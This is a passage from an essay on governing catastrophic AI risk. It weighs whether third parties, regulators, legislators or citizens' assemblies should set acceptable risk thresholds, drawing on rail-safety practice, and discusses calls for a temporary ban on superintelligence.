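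Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. It suggests that, until then, independent bodies could enforce standards through voluntary agreements. In November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI capability that would also apply across companies, but the companies would negotiate those limits among themselves.

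A regulator could impose the same criterion on every developer. It would need far more expertise and access than the AI Office has had so far, and could use evaluators like METR to provide what it lacks. But technical expertise does not qualify anyone to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable in exchange for a new medicine or faster economic growth.

Legislators have a better claim to set the acceptance threshold because voters can remove them. They could set a maximum probability for each severity of harm, and regulators could translate these limits into tests and safeguards. This would resemble the design targets in rail, where lawmakers set the failure rate and engineers work out how to meet it.

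Legislators would also need better information than the public has now. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full METR report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could see the redacted evidence in a confidential hearing without competitors seeing it. Still, a catastrophe could kill people in Kenya or India, who cannot vote for California's legislators.

### Asking the people at risk

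British rail practice takes account of public preferences indirectly, through the value of preventing a fatality. Most people have some experience of the road risks on which that figure is based, but nobody has experienced a one in 10,000 chance of extinction. Answers to a survey question about such a risk could depend heavily on the wording, such as whether it gives a probability or 800,000 expected deaths.

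How much risk people will accept also depends on what the technology is for. As Fischhoff and colleagues argued, people accept options rather than levels of risk. Someone might tolerate a small chance of disaster for a cure for cancer, but none for a slightly better office assistant. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and question experts, could compare such options more carefully than a survey. It would still need international members to represent the people at risk and a government willing to act on its conclusions.

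Others hold that no present level of extinction risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The argument for this position is that extinction is irreversible, that most of those at risk have not agreed to it, and that nobody can yet estimate the probability well enough to show that it is low.

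The usual objection is that nobody can prove zero risk and that delay also causes harm, such as deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure. This objection is strong against a permanent zero-risk rule but weaker against a temporary ban, because most potential benefits would still be available later, though not to patients who died in the meantime. Supporters of a ban also don't have to agree on a numerical threshold in advance, but someone would eventually have to judge whether scientists had reached a consensus and whether the public had agreed.
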